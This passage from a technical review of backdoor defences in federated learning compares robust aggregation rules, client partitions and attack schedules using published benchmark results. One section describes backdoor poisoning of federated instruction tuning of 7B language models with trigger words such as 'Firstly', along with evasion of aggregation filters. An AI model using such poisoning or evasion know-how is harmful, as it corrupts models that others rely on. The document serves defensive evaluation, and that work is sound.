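A cruder approach is to run secure aggregation separately on small groups of clients and compare the groups' sums. *CQSA* (2026) proposes a clustered form of secure aggregation. In the running example, a group of ten honest clients would have a sum of −0.20, while the attacker's group would have +0.32. The server could drop that group, but it would lose nine honest clients' updates along with the attacker's. Larger groups protect privacy better but make the attacker harder to detect.

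The server can also test the combined model on data it holds, or add noise to it. Testing takes little compute, but the server doesn't know the trigger, and ordinary test data will not contain it. Even if the server notices something odd, it cannot tell which client caused it, so it can only reject the whole round. If the attacker is in nearly every round, that would end the training.

Trusted hardware avoids much of the conflict. *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) mentions robust rules designed for Intel SGX, a processor feature that runs a program in a sealed area, where the machine's owner can't see its data. A filter in a sealed area could inspect every update without the operator seeing any of them. Google's newer Gboard system already trains in sealed areas, so it could presumably run a filter there. The filter would have to work on typing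 data, though, because that is what phones now upload.

### Knowledge that only the experimenter has

Even where the server sees every update, a defence may need a number that nobody can supply. Multi-Krum, for example, takes the number of updates to discard as an input. In their backdoor tests, Dao and colleagues give it the exact number of malicious updates in each round, which they know because they created the attackers.

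A defence that is given the exact number of attackers in each round has a large advantage. When a server samples ten clients from 100, of which ten are malicious, about 33% of rounds contain no attacker, 41% contain one and 26% contain two or more. An operator who always assumed one would be wrong in most rounds. Dao and colleagues report that Multi-Krum never raised a false alarm in rounds without attackers, but it could not have raised one, because it was set to discard nothing in those rounds.

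Their version also discards fewer honest clients' updates than the one Shejwalkar and colleagues describe. With one attacker among ten clients, it keeps nine updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues' rule keeps $c$ updates, where $n - c > 2m + 2$ for $n$ clients and $m$ attackers, so it could keep at most five. The trimmed mean also needs $m$ as an input. A fair test would choose $m$ in advance from the range in the deployment's description and use the same value in every round, including rounds without an attacker. The evaluator should then repeat the test with $m$ set too low and too high.

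Root data is a more reasonable requirement, depending on the deployment. It need not come from the clients, so Dao and colleagues seem too strict in excluding FLTrust on the grounds that a server holding clean data contradicts the privacy guarantees of federated learning. A hospital consortium could use public scans, or scans that one member has permission to share, and a keyboard developer could pay people to type. It is harder to ensure that such data resembles what the clients hold. If the people paid to type all write formal Portuguese, the defence may mistake honest teenagers for attackers. The test should therefore use root data from a source that the operator would have in deployment. A random sample of the clients' own data, which is easy to take in a simulation, would make the defence look too good.

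### Histories and storage

FLDetector predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones, so it cannot check a client that takes part only once. Khan and colleagues consider both FLDetector and FedRecover incompatible with cross-device training for this reason.

The keyboard figures support them, since no phone took part more than eight times in the 530 rounds of the Portuguese model. The problem doesn't show up in a simulation with 100 clients and ten per round, because each client returns about every ten rounds.

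Hospitals return every round, but their training can be over within ten rounds, which leaves FLDetector little time to collect a history and still act on it. When it finds an attacker, it removes that client and restarts training. Restarting is practical for a consortium with short runs.

FedRecover needs the whole record of training, as well as fresh updates from clients at the beginning and end of recovery and at regular intervals in between. In a run on MNIST with the slow FedSGD method, Khan and colleagues needed about 200 gigabytes to store the updates. With 100 clients and 1,000 rounds, that is about two megabytes per update.

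For the Portuguese keyboard, 530 rounds with 6,500 phones each produce about 3.4 million updates. At four bytes per parameter, these would fill 33 to 61 terabytes, which Google could easily store. The more serious problems are that FedRecover would have to call back particular phones months later, and that the stored updates would be sensitive, because attacks cited by Lycklama and colleagues can reconstruct people's data from them. With secure aggregation, Google would have no individual updates to store.

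FedRecover may not be worth using even where it can run. In one comparison by Khan and colleagues, it reached about 76% accuracy, while retraining from scratch without the attackers reached about 80% for the same amount of client work. Their attacks were untargeted, so the comparison doesn't show how well either method removes backdoors, but it does make retraining the obvious baseline. Researchers still design defences that rely on histories. *SecureAFL* (2026), for federations whose clients report at different times, uses past updates to estimate what the absent clients would have sent.

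Server computation is rarely the obstacle. Dao and colleagues measured between 0.33 and 0.58 seconds per aggregation for every rule they timed, including the plain average. Multi-Krum compares all pairs of updates, so 6,500 clients would need about 21 million comparisons, compared with 45 for ten clients, but this is still feasible in a data centre. The server would also have to hold all 6,500 updates in memory at once, about 62 to 114 gigabytes, whereas a plain average can add each update as it arrives.

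### Accuracy lost when nobody attacks

An operator bears the drawbacks of a defence in every round, even though most rounds may contain no attacker. In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the accuracy of different rules without an attack, using CIFAR-10 divided unevenly among 1,000 clients. Dao and colleagues published newer figures in 2025.

| Rule | 2021 comparison | 2025 benchmark |
|---|---|---|
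| Plain average | 86.6% | 74.8% |
| Norm bound | 86.6% | 73.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% | 70.8% |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% | 72.5% |
| Median | 84.2% | 54.1% |
| CRFL | 64.1% | not reported |
| Krum | 46.9% | 68.2% |

The newer figures are listed under FEMNIST, the handwriting dataset, but they are almost certainly for CIFAR-10. The plain average scores close to the 74% that Dao and colleagues report elsewhere for their CIFAR-10 model, and the FoolsGold rule scores 10.2%, about what guessing would achieve with CIFAR-10's ten classes rather than FEMNIST's 62.

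The norm bound lowers accuracy only slightly in both columns, but the columns disagree widely on Krum and the median. Krum loses 40 points in the first and under seven in the second, while the median goes from a small loss to a large one. The two tests differ in the number of clients and the baseline accuracy, among other things, and the published figures don't show which difference matters. Small gaps in the 2025 column may also mean little. If Multi-Krum was given the true number of attackers in this run too, it should have discarded nothing and matched the plain average, yet it scored 2.3 points lower.

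The accuracy losses in this table don't reliably predict the loss in a particular deployment. An evaluator can measure that loss by running the defence without attackers on the deployment's own model and data, which takes much less work than a full set of attack simulations. If Krum halves the accuracy in that run, the evaluator can skip the simulations.

### Three defences for the keyboard

The check below applies to Gboard's older system, in which phones send updates. It covers the two models that use secure aggregation separately from the rest.

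| Check | Norm bound enforced by the server | Multi-Krum | FLDetector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models without secure aggregation | Can run | Can run with an assumed number of attackers | Cannot run, because phones return too rarely |
| Models with secure aggregation | Needs proofs far larger than those Ma and colleagues tested | Needs a cryptographic way to compare hidden updates | Cannot run |
| Accuracy lost without an attack, in the two comparisons above | 0 to 1.5 points | 0.4 to 2.3 points | 0.7 points (2025 only) |
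| Decision | Simulate | Simulate after a privacy review | Reject |

The norm bound is the easiest case. Honest phones already clip their updates, so checking the norms again on the server doesn't affect them. The simulation should compare a server that checks the norms with one that relies on the phones to clip, because the server's check is the protection the operator would be adding.

Multi-Krum benefits from large rounds because the share of malicious phones varies much less from round to round than in a simulation with ten clients. If the attacker controls 1% of phones, a round of 6,500 will contain about 65 malicious ones, and rarely more than 90. An operator could set $m$ to 90 and, by the rule that Shejwalkar and colleagues give, still keep up to 6,317 updates. This choice of $m$ depends entirely on the assumed 1%.

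The privacy review is needed because Gboard's differential privacy guarantee relies on a limit to how far one phone can change the total. Under Multi-Krum, a phone's update can also affect which other updates the server keeps, so the existing guarantee would no longer cover the system. Google would need to prove a new one before deploying the defence.

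## Building a realistic client population

The norm bound and Multi-Krum are still candidates for the keyboard, so the evaluator needs simulated phones to test them on. The main task is deciding which training examples each client holds. A client's data largely determines its honest update, and many defences work by comparing each client's update with the others. If the simulated clients are more alike than the real ones, those defences will perform better in simulation than in deployment.

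### Dividing one dataset by formula

CIFAR-10 and MNIST each come as a single pile of images, so researchers have to invent the clients. The usual method, the Dirichlet partition, deals out one class at a time. For each class, the experimenter draws a random share $q_k$ for each of the $N$ clients, with the shares adding up to 1, and gives client $k$ that fraction of the images. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how probable each set of shares is:

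$$p(q_1, \dots, q_N) \propto \prod_{k=1}^{N} q_k^{\alpha - 1}$$

When $\alpha$ is above 1, the most probable outcome is an equal split. When it is below 1, the probability piles up at the extremes, where a few clients get almost everything. Each client's share is $1/N$ on average whatever the value of $\alpha$, but the standard deviation changes:

$$\mathrm{sd}(q_k) = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\frac{N-1}{N\alpha + 1}}$$

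For three clients, this is about 3 percentage points at $\alpha = 100$, 30 points at 0.5 and 41 points at 0.1. Suppose there are 1,000 images each of cats, trucks and aeroplanes. A draw at $\alpha = 0.5$ might look like this:

| Client | Cats | Trucks | Aeroplanes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 80 | 350 | 1,130 |
| B | 250 | 20 | 600 | 870 |
| C | 50 | 900 | 50 | 1,000 |

Client C is honest, but nine in ten of its images are trucks, so its update will push the model towards predicting "truck". A malicious client that relabels images of other things as trucks pushes the model in a similar direction.

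In the typical test, with 100 clients and $\alpha = 0.5$, clients have an average of 50 images of each CIFAR-10 class, with a standard deviation of about 70. FLPoison, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, appears to apply the formula in a different order, drawing a mix of classes for each client and keeping the clients equal in size. Two papers that report $\alpha = 0.5$ may therefore have tested different populations.

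The main alternative comes from a 2020 attack paper by Fang, Cao, Jia and Gong, and Khan and colleagues call it FCJ. The experimenter splits the clients into as many groups as there are classes, $C$. An image of class $i$ goes to group $i$ with probability $b$, the bias, and to each of the other groups with probability $(1-b)/(C-1)$. The clients within a group then share its images at random. (Khan and colleagues print the second probability as $b/(C-1)$, presumably by mistake, since the total would then be 1 only at $b = 0.5$.)

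With CIFAR-10, 100 clients and a bias of 0.5, each client gets about 250 images of its group's class and 28 of every other class. The groups differ from one another, but the ten clients within each group have nearly the same mix of classes. Khan and colleagues plotted the sizes and label counts of FCJ and Dirichlet clients. FCJ clients were almost equal in size and nearly always had every class. Dirichlet clients varied widely in both respects, as clients in natural datasets do, so Khan and colleagues consider Dirichlet closer to the real world. Dirichlet is therefore the better of the two formulas for label counts, but that doesn't make its clients resemble real people in other ways.

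### Datasets that come already divided

A natural partition keeps together the data that one person or institution produced. The four below are the most useful for backdoor tests. Dao and colleagues include all of them in their benchmark except Stack Overflow, which Khan and colleagues used.

| Dataset | Each client is | Clients | Average examples per client | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | A writer | 3,550 | 227 | Recognising handwritten characters |
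| Reddit | An author | 83,293 | 247 | Predicting the next word |
| Stack Overflow | A user | 342,477 | 397 | Predicting the next word, or a question's tags |
| Sentiment140 | A Twitter user | 660,120 | 2.4 | Telling positive tweets from negative ones |

Researchers still edit these datasets. Dao and colleagues drop Reddit authors with fewer than 100 posts so that each client has enough data to train on. This is sensible for training, but it removes people who write little, whose updates would probably be the most erratic. Khan and colleagues treat 300 randomly chosen FEMNIST writers as organisations. An evaluator who uses a natural dataset should find out who is missing from it.

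A natural partition also represents only the users whose data it contains. Stack Overflow posts are mostly about programming, whereas people type about other things on their phones. Even so, each user's vocabulary and interests come from a real person rather than a formula.

### What label counts leave out

A Dirichlet partition of CIFAR-10 gives clients different proportions of each class, but every client's cat pictures come from the same distribution. Real clients also differ in the inputs themselves. Two hospitals may image the same disease with different scanners, and two people may write the same letter differently. Zhang and colleagues note that current defences mostly deal with differences in labels and in the amount of data, while differences in the inputs and in data quality remain underexplored. If one hospital's scanner prints a small mark in the corner of every image, the hospital's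 honest update might resemble that of an attacker using a patch trigger.

*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Sagar, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds both relationships between data and changes in data over time to the list. Either could interfere with particular defences. FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another, on the assumption that attackers act alike and honest clients don't. Phones whose owners share a dialect or follow the same football club would break that assumption. FLDetector could wrongly flag a hospital that has just bought a new scanner as an attacker, because the hospital's updates would no longer match its history.

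Clients can also be related through shared sources of data. If several companies train on the same poisoned public dataset, they all carry the backdoor without knowing it. A partition that assigns poisoned data to clients independently would almost never produce this case.

### Why varied clients are harder to defend

In the running example of nine honest clients and one attacker, the median and the trimmed mean stopped the attack only because every honest update was −0.02. If the honest updates varied but had the same average, they might be −0.40, −0.30, −0.20, −0.10, −0.02, +0.05, +0.15, +0.25 and +0.39.

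The attacker still sends +0.50, so the plain average stays at +0.032. The trimmed mean now gives about +0.028, barely better than no defence, because it discards both the attacker's value and an honest −0.40 that partly offset it. The median gives +0.015, which is better but still has the wrong sign.

The attacker can also avoid being trimmed at all. If it sends +0.38, the trimmed mean discards the honest client at +0.39 and keeps the attacker. Variety among honest clients therefore gives the attacker more room to manipulate the average and makes unusual honest clients look malicious. Neither problem can arise when the honest clients are identical.

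### Untargeted attacks on different data

Khan and colleagues tested this with untargeted attacks, so none of the numbers in this section come from backdoor attacks. Unless stated otherwise, 20% of the clients were malicious and knew the aggregation rule. In the main attack, which they call Stat-Opt, the malicious clients calculate the average honest update and send a scaled update in the opposite direction.

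With the trimmed mean, the attack reduced accuracy by less than 1 point on MNIST and by up to 50 points on CIFAR-10. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Elsewhere, the same paper reports a 2-point drop on MNIST, from 98% to 96%, and a 28-point drop, from 70.8% to 42.7%, in a separate CIFAR-10 run with a different network, AlexNet. But accuracy fell far more on CIFAR-10 in every version.

FedRecover had similar trouble. After an attack on MNIST, it restored accuracy to 91%, one point below the original. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, accuracy remained 11 and 19 points below the original, respectively.

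To see the effect of the partition, Khan and colleagues kept the dataset fixed. They used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, again with the trimmed mean:

| Partition | No attack | Under Stat-Opt |
|---|---|---|
| FCJ, almost even (bias 0.1) | 89% | 84% |
| FCJ, very uneven (bias 0.9) | 84% | 75% |
| Dirichlet, moderately uneven ($\alpha$ 0.5) | 88% | 80% |
| Dirichlet, very uneven ($\alpha$ 0.1) | 86% | 59% |

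The loss is 9 points in the most uneven FCJ population and 27 in the most uneven Dirichlet one. A stronger attack, which searches for the largest push the rule lets through, brought the last figure down to 51%. Khan and colleagues attribute the difference between the populations to the near-twins in FCJ, because honest clients with similar data produce similar updates. This fits the mechanism, but an FCJ bias of 0.9 and a Dirichlet $\alpha$ of 0.1 don't represent the same amount of unevenness. Dirichlet clients also differ in size, which may contribute. An evaluator can safely conclude that "tested on uneven data" means little without the formula and its parameter.

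FLDetector gave the most extreme result. It flagged every malicious client and no honest ones on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but missed every malicious client on FEMNIST. Khan and colleagues had added slight noise to the images or labels in all three tests to make the task harder. They attribute the failure to FEMNIST's natural variety, which is plausible, but the FEMNIST test also had 62 classes instead of ten and 300 clients instead of 100.

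Not every natural dataset favours the attacker. On Stack Overflow, with plain averaging and 50 users per round, Stat-Opt did serious damage at 20% malicious clients and none below 2%, though another passage puts the threshold at 5%. Shejwalkar and colleagues had found a ten-point loss on FEMNIST with only 0.01% malicious clients. The comparison suggests that researchers shouldn't assume a fraction of attackers tolerable on one dataset is tolerable on another. It doesn't show that text is safer, because the attacks and training settings also differ.

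CIFAR-10 also has the same number of images in every class, which is rare in real data. Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the training images from nine of the ten classes and repeated the attack. Overall accuracy under attack was 48%, higher than the 43% with balanced data. But accuracy averaged over classes was only 27%, because it fell sharply on the rare classes and not on the common one. If a deployment has a rare class that matters, such as an uncommon disease, the simulated population needs to include it at a realistic frequency.

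### Backdoors on different data

The cleanest comparison for backdoors comes from FLPoison, in which Zhang and colleagues kept the dataset (MNIST) and the model fixed and changed only the partition. Each figure below is the average ASR over six backdoor attacks and one targeted label-flipping attack, which is not a backdoor because it has no trigger.

| Defence | Evenly divided data | Dirichlet, $\alpha$ 0.5 |
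|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 90.9% | 75.7% |
| Median | 59.4% | 49.7% |
| Krum | 20.0% | 45.8% |
| Multi-Krum | 19.0% | 54.6% |
| DeepSight | 23.5% | 54.0% |
| FLAME | 6.3% | 40.3% |
| FLTrust | 21.0% | 13.8% |

When the data was uneven, the attacks were somewhat less successful against the plain average, but their success more than doubled against Krum, Multi-Krum and DeepSight and rose sixfold against FLAME. All four defences depend on comparing clients with one another. Krum, Multi-Krum and FLAME also performed clearly worse with the slower FedSGD method. FLTrust held up well, but Zhang and colleagues explain that its root data had the same distribution as the clients' data.

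FoolsGold's apparent improvement is even larger, from 76.0% to 35.5%, as its assumption about varied honest clients would predict. But this is not evidence of a good defence, because its models averaged 25% accuracy on uneven data, in a digit-recognition task where most methods exceed 80%.

Uneven data doesn't affect all attacks in the same way. With FedSGD, the average success rate of BadNets across the defences rose from 50% to 90% when the data became uneven, while that of the distributed attack DBA fell from 45% to 18%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the effect of uneven data on such attacks is unclear.

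The BackFed benchmark includes FEMNIST, divided by writer, which makes its clients somewhat more realistic. Each figure below is a pure backdoor result, averaging ASR over the last 30 rounds of the attack with 10% of clients malicious. Each cell gives the CIFAR-10 figure first, then the FEMNIST figure.

| Attack | Plain average | Median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 58.2% / 65.2% | 59.5% / 26.4% | 5.1% / 0.2% |
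| DBA (patch in pieces) | 37.8% / 0.2% | 16.2% / 0.2% | 1.8% / 0.1% |
| Edge-case (rare inputs as the trigger) | 46.6% / 91.6% | 50.7% / 88.5% | 32.5% / 96.5% |
| A3FL (patch optimised against the model) | 96.9% / 60.1% | 98.9% / 53.7% | 31.9% / 3.4% |
| IBA (trigger made by a neural network) | 100% / 97.6% | 100% / 99.8% | 100% / 100% |

The natural dataset, FEMNIST, is easier to defend than CIFAR-10 in some cases and harder in others. The median lets through less than half as much of the fixed-patch attack on FEMNIST as on CIFAR-10, but Krum, which partly defends against rare inputs on CIFAR-10, provides no defence against them on FEMNIST.

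The partition can't be assumed to cause these differences, because almost everything else changes too. The CIFAR-10 experiment uses 100 clients, ten per round, with ten classes and a ResNet-18. The FEMNIST experiment uses 3,550 clients, 30 per round, with 62 classes and LeNet, a much smaller network. Dao and colleagues attribute A3FL's weaker results on FEMNIST to the small grey images, which leave less room to optimise a trigger. To isolate the partition's effect, an evaluator would have to shuffle the FEMNIST images among the same writers and run the test again.

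The better filter also differs between the two datasets, so anyone choosing from the CIFAR-10 results alone would pick the wrong one for FEMNIST. On CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum caught 83% of the malicious updates in the fixed-patch attack and DeepSight caught 10%. On FEMNIST, Multi-Krum caught 26% and DeepSight caught 94%.

For rare inputs on FEMNIST, Multi-Krum caught only 2.1% of the malicious updates, even though it was given the number of them in each round. Picking clients at random would have caught about 10%. The malicious updates must therefore have been closer to the other updates than many honest ones were. This probably also explains why Krum did slightly worse than plain averaging there, since the one update it kept may often have been the attacker's.

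### From small images to language and medicine

Most of this evidence comes from classifying small images. Sagar and colleagues compared six well-known attack papers, and all six used image classification, though four added another task, such as predicting text or detecting breast cancer. The 50 defence papers reviewed by Khan and colleagues relied almost entirely on image classification. BackFed uses models with fewer than 20 million parameters because phones have limited resources, which suits a phone keyboard but not a company that adapts a large language model.

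Dao and colleagues ran backdoor attacks on text but didn't test any defence there. On Reddit, the attacker trained a next-word model to complete "pasta from Astoria tastes" with "delicious". On Sentiment140, a fixed sentence at the start of a tweet made a small language model classify the tweet as positive. In both cases the attacker controlled 10% of clients and scaled up its updates. The attack success rate stayed above 95% during the attack and for 200 rounds afterwards. The Reddit model is the closest of these to Gboard, but it is much larger. Its vocabulary of 50,000 words, at 200 numbers per word, alone uses 10 million parameters, more than twice the size of the largest Gboard model in the deployment description.

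*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) simulated ten clients who jointly trained a larger language model to answer questions. The model was either Llama-2-7B or Vicuna-7B, each with seven billion parameters. Using LoRA, the clients trained and sent only a small add-on to the model. No client was malicious, but some of the clients' data contained poisoned examples, as if they had downloaded it from a contaminated public source. The trigger was an ordinary word, "Firstly", or a rare string such as "tq".

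With 10% of the training data poisoned and spread over all the clients, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 93% and 99.5%. With only 2% poisoned, it was still above 70%. The ASR also depended heavily on how many clients held poisoned data. With the poison ratio fixed at 10%, it was below 1% when one client in ten held poisoned data and above 60% when four in ten did.

The results are more favourable than the abstract's description of existing defences as "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat. Krum and a filter called FreqFed kept the ASR close to zero as long as fewer than half the clients held poisoned data. Both failed once affected clients were the majority, when their assumptions no longer hold. A third method, FoundationFL, failed to stop the backdoor in either case.

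Krum's success when fewer than half of the clients are poisoned also calls for some caution, because Zhao and colleagues ran their main experiments with evenly divided data, the easiest case for Krum. Companies adapting a language model would have different documents and customers, and the FLPoison results suggest that Krum would then do worse. For such a deployment, the evaluator should ask the members where they get their training data. If most of them use the same public source, most clients in the test population need to have poisoned data from that source.

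Medical data is harder to match. BackFed contains none, as Dao and colleagues acknowledge, and FLPoison uses only MNIST and CIFAR-10. Neither covers speech. FLamby, a 2022 collection of healthcare datasets built for cross-silo learning, is a natural starting point for hospitals. Khan and colleagues cite it as an effort to mirror real-world conditions, but an evaluator would have to add the attacks.

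### Choosing a population without seeing the data

The operator can often get counts of the clients' data even though it can't look at the data itself. Hospitals can report how many scans they have for each diagnosis without sharing the scans. Phones can use secure aggregation, where each phone sends a 1 for its dataset-size bracket and a 0 for every other bracket, and the server learns only the totals. These totals form a histogram of client dataset sizes that the simulated population should reproduce.

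When there are many clients and a modest number of classes, such counts also give a rough estimate of $\alpha$. By the formula above, the standard deviation of the clients' shares is about $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$ times their mean. For example, if the number of trucks per client has a standard deviation of twice its mean, $\alpha$ is about 0.25. Choosing $\alpha$ this way is better justified than using 0.5 because earlier papers did.

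For the keyboard, a Dirichlet partition makes little sense, because next-word prediction has thousands of possible words and people differ in how they combine them. Stack Overflow, divided by user, is a better choice. It has 342,477 clients, about two-fifths of the estimated number of phones for Portuguese in Portugal. The evaluator should keep each user's posts together and include users with few posts.

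To test a defence for a consortium of six hospitals, the evaluator can use the real label counts instead of generating them with a formula, but also needs images from six different places. Splitting one hospital's scans among six simulated hospitals would remove the differences between scanners that could confuse a defence. If only a pooled dataset is available, the evaluator could crudely imitate these differences by giving each simulated hospital its own contrast and noise level. With so few clients, a single random split can be unusually easy or hard, so the test needs several.

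The evaluator can then check whether the simulated clients disagree about as much as the real ones. For $K$ updates in a round, a simple measure is

$$D = \frac{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \lVert \Delta_k \rVert^2}{\left\lVert \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \Delta_k \right\rVert^2}$$

The numerator is the average squared length of the updates, and the denominator is the squared length of their average. If all the updates are identical, $D$ is 1. If they have equal lengths and point in unrelated directions, $D$ is about $K$, because they mostly cancel out when averaged. Both quantities can be computed from sums over clients, so an operator could compute $D$ even under secure aggregation, provided each phone also submits the squared length of its update.

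Suppose $D$ is 40 in live rounds of 100 clients and 5 in simulated ones. The simulated clients are then far too alike, and the evaluator needs a lower $\alpha$ or a more varied dataset. The comparison is fair only if the live and simulated rounds use the same model, training settings, round size and stage of training. Even then, a live round may already contain attackers, a malicious phone can report a false length for its update, and $D$ cannot reveal clusters of similar users. If the server sees individual updates, it can look for these clusters by comparing pairs of updates.

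Some uncertainty about the real population will remain, so testing on several populations is safer than arguing for one. For Multi-Krum on the keyboard, these might be Stack Overflow as it stands, a version in which groups of users share topics, and a control with the posts shuffled among users. If Multi-Krum stops the backdoor only in the control, it has worked only on a population that the keyboard will never have.

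## Simulating who takes part in each round

After giving the simulated phones data, the evaluator has to decide how often the malicious ones take part in a round. Published tests differ so much on this that the same defence can look nearly perfect in one and useless in another.

### Attack schedules

Most tests use one of three schedules:

- In a single-shot attack, malicious clients get into one round only, and scale up their updates to make the most of it.
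- In a fixed-frequency attack, one malicious client takes part every $f$ rounds.
- In a multi-shot attack, malicious clients take part repeatedly during an attack window.

The experimenter also chooses between forced participation, which places malicious clients in particular rounds, and random participation, in which the server samples them like any other client. *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025) gives the usual justification for forced participation, which is that the attacker has compromised enough clients that the server always picks some of them.

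When rounds are large, an attacker needs few clients to appear in almost every round. With 6,500 of Portugal's 830,000 phones in each round, an attacker controlling about 590 phones (0.07%) would have at least one in 99% of rounds, but would fill only four or five of the 6,500 places on average. A simulation that forces one malicious client into every ten-client round gives the attacker a tenth of the places. To get that share in Portugal, the attacker would need to control 83,000 phones.

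A schedule that forces an attacker into set rounds implies a compromised fraction of clients, even if a paper reports only "one attacker". Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, link the two by setting $f = 1/(\epsilon n)$, where one attacker appears every $f$ rounds, $\epsilon$ is the compromised fraction and $n$ is the number of clients per round. With their 30 clients per round, one attacker in every round corresponds to 3.3% of clients being compromised, and one in every tenth round to 0.33%.

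"Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?" compared attackers forced into rounds on a fixed schedule with attackers sampled at random. It used digits handwritten by 3,383 people and a backdoor that made the model read certain writers' sevens as ones. The forced attackers did only slightly better, and both kinds did worse when the attacker controlled less than 1% of clients. The attackers scaled up their updates and split the work evenly when several were selected for the same round. Random sampling weakens attacks much more when they need particular clients to appear together, as the distributed attack DBA does.

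*Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) defends fixed schedules because results vary less between runs, which makes methods easier to compare. It says the substitution assumes at most one attacker per round and a population much larger than the number of attackers. The typical simulation breaks the first condition, since 26% of its rounds contain two or more attackers.

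Random participation does not make every attack weak either. In *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022), the attacker took part in 100 randomly chosen rounds out of 500, on unevenly divided CIFAR-10, and contributed 2% of the updates in that period. After it ended, an ordinary backdoor attack still succeeded 25% of the time. When the attacker had anticipated the honest clients' next updates, the success rate was about 65%.

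### How much of the training the attacker gets

Suppose the server picks $n$ of $N$ clients at random and the attacker controls $M$ of them. The chance that a round contains at least one malicious client is

$$P = 1 - \binom{N-M}{n} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

The expected number of malicious clients in the round is $nM/N$. If the server weights all clients equally, each has a weight of $1/n$, so their expected combined weight is

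$$E[W] = \frac{1}{n} \cdot \frac{nM}{N} = \frac{M}{N}$$

Whether the server picks ten clients or 10,000, the attacker's expected weight per round equals the fraction of clients that are compromised. Multiplying this by the number of rounds gives the expected summed weight, a rough measure of how much the attacker contributed to training.

| | Typical simulation | A million clients | Portuguese keyboard, 0.01% | Portuguese keyboard, 1% |
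|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | 100 | 1,000,000 | 830,000 | 830,000 |
| Malicious clients | 10 | 100 | 83 | 8,300 |
| Clients per round | 10 | 1,000 | 6,500 | 6,500 |
| Rounds with an attacker | 67% | 9.5% | 48% | practically all |
| Expected weight per round | 10% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Summed weight over 300 rounds | 30 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 3 |

A summed weight of 1 equals one round in which the attacker alone decides how the model changes. The attacker gets the equivalent of 30 such rounds in the typical simulation and 3% of one in the million-client federation. The share of rounds with an attacker is a poor substitute for this measure because, at 0.01%, the keyboard's attacker is present in nearly half the rounds but has no more summed weight than the attacker in the second column.

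In a consortium of six hospitals, forced and random participation are identical because every hospital takes part in every round. One malicious hospital accumulates a weight of about 1.7 in ten rounds, more than 50 times what attackers who make up 0.01% of clients accumulate in 300 rounds.

Summed weight doesn't predict the ASR, because attackers can scale their updates and honest training gradually weakens a backdoor. The sum is most useful when the server limits the length of updates. With plain averaging and no limit, a malicious client may need to appear only once for the attack to succeed. Shejwalkar and colleagues let their untargeted attacker multiply its update by as much as $10^{20}$ in that case. Varying the number of clients per round made no noticeable difference to their attacks, except for model poisoning against plain averaging, where larger rounds helped the attacker by making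 it more likely that at least one malicious client was selected.

The timing of that first appearance may partly explain why they found plain averaging so robust. Their FEMNIST simulation had 34,000 clients and ran for 500 rounds of 50 clients each. With 0.01% of clients compromised, the server would pick a malicious one only two or three times in the whole run, and on average not until about round 200. They scored each run by the highest accuracy the model reached at any point, so its accuracy before the first malicious update could still set the score. An operator who releases the final model would not get that benefit. The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain, since the paper gives it as ten points in the introduction and about two in the results section.

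Sample size also affects how much the attacker's weight varies from round to round. *FAROS* (2026), a backdoor defence, assumes that honest clients are the majority in every round. If 20% of clients are compromised, a common proportion in the literature, and each round samples ten of 100 clients, this assumption fails in about 2.5% of rounds, or seven or eight times in 300. With 6,500 clients per round it would practically never fail, so a small simulation can understate how well such a defence would work in large rounds.

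### Why single-shot and multi-shot tests disagree

Dao and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on CIFAR-10 with the same fixed patch as the trigger. All the figures below are backdoor success rates, averaged over 30 rounds. (RFA, a rule not mentioned so far, replaces the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.)

| Defence | Single-shot, scaled updates | Multi-shot, random participation |
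|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.4% | 58.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8% | 82.6% |
| RFA | 23.3% | 81.0% |
| Median | 49.8% | 59.5% |
| Norm bound | 0.0% | 48.9% |
| Krum | 75.8% | 5.1% |

Trimmed mean discards extreme values. Scaling makes the single-shot updates extreme in nearly every parameter, so the rule removes them. In the multi-shot attack, the malicious clients don't scale their updates, and most of their training images are clean. The values in their updates therefore mostly fall within the range of the honest clients' values, so trimmed mean keeps them.

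Dao and colleagues don't explain RFA's result, but the reason may lie in its use of the geometric median. Each update pulls on the median with the same force however far away it is, so scaling an update gains the attacker very little. A malicious update of ordinary size still pulls as hard as an honest one, and it can do so round after round. The norm bound has a similar weakness, because it drastically shortens a scaled update but leaves an ordinary one unchanged.

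Krum has the opposite weakness because it selects an update with close neighbours. According to Dao and colleagues, the scaled updates are far from the honest ones but close to each other, so Krum treats them as the consensus. The multi-shot attack usually produces no such group because most rounds contain one malicious client or none. When there is one, its update tends to lie slightly apart from the rest.

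This failure depends on how many malicious clients share the single round, which the paper leaves unclear. It says they all take part, but ten malicious clients would fill a ten-client round and leave trimmed mean no honest updates, so there were presumably fewer. On the handwriting dataset, where rounds have 30 clients, Krum let through only 0.6% of the single-shot attack.

Only the single-shot attackers scale their updates, so the two columns differ in more than the schedule. To separate the effects of scaling and schedule, an evaluator would need two further runs, one with unscaled updates in a single round and one with scaled updates spread over many rounds. The multi-shot figure is more relevant for the keyboard's norm bound, which would have scored perfectly in a test with only the single-shot attack.

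### Simulating hundreds of thousands of clients

Khan and colleagues ran a Stack Overflow test with 342,477 users, 50 of whom took part in each of 1,500 rounds. An untargeted attack did not harm plain averaging when fewer than 2% of users were malicious, and they conclude that plain averaging is robust at large scale. BackFed's test on tweets had more clients, 660,120, but used only one compromised fraction, 10%.

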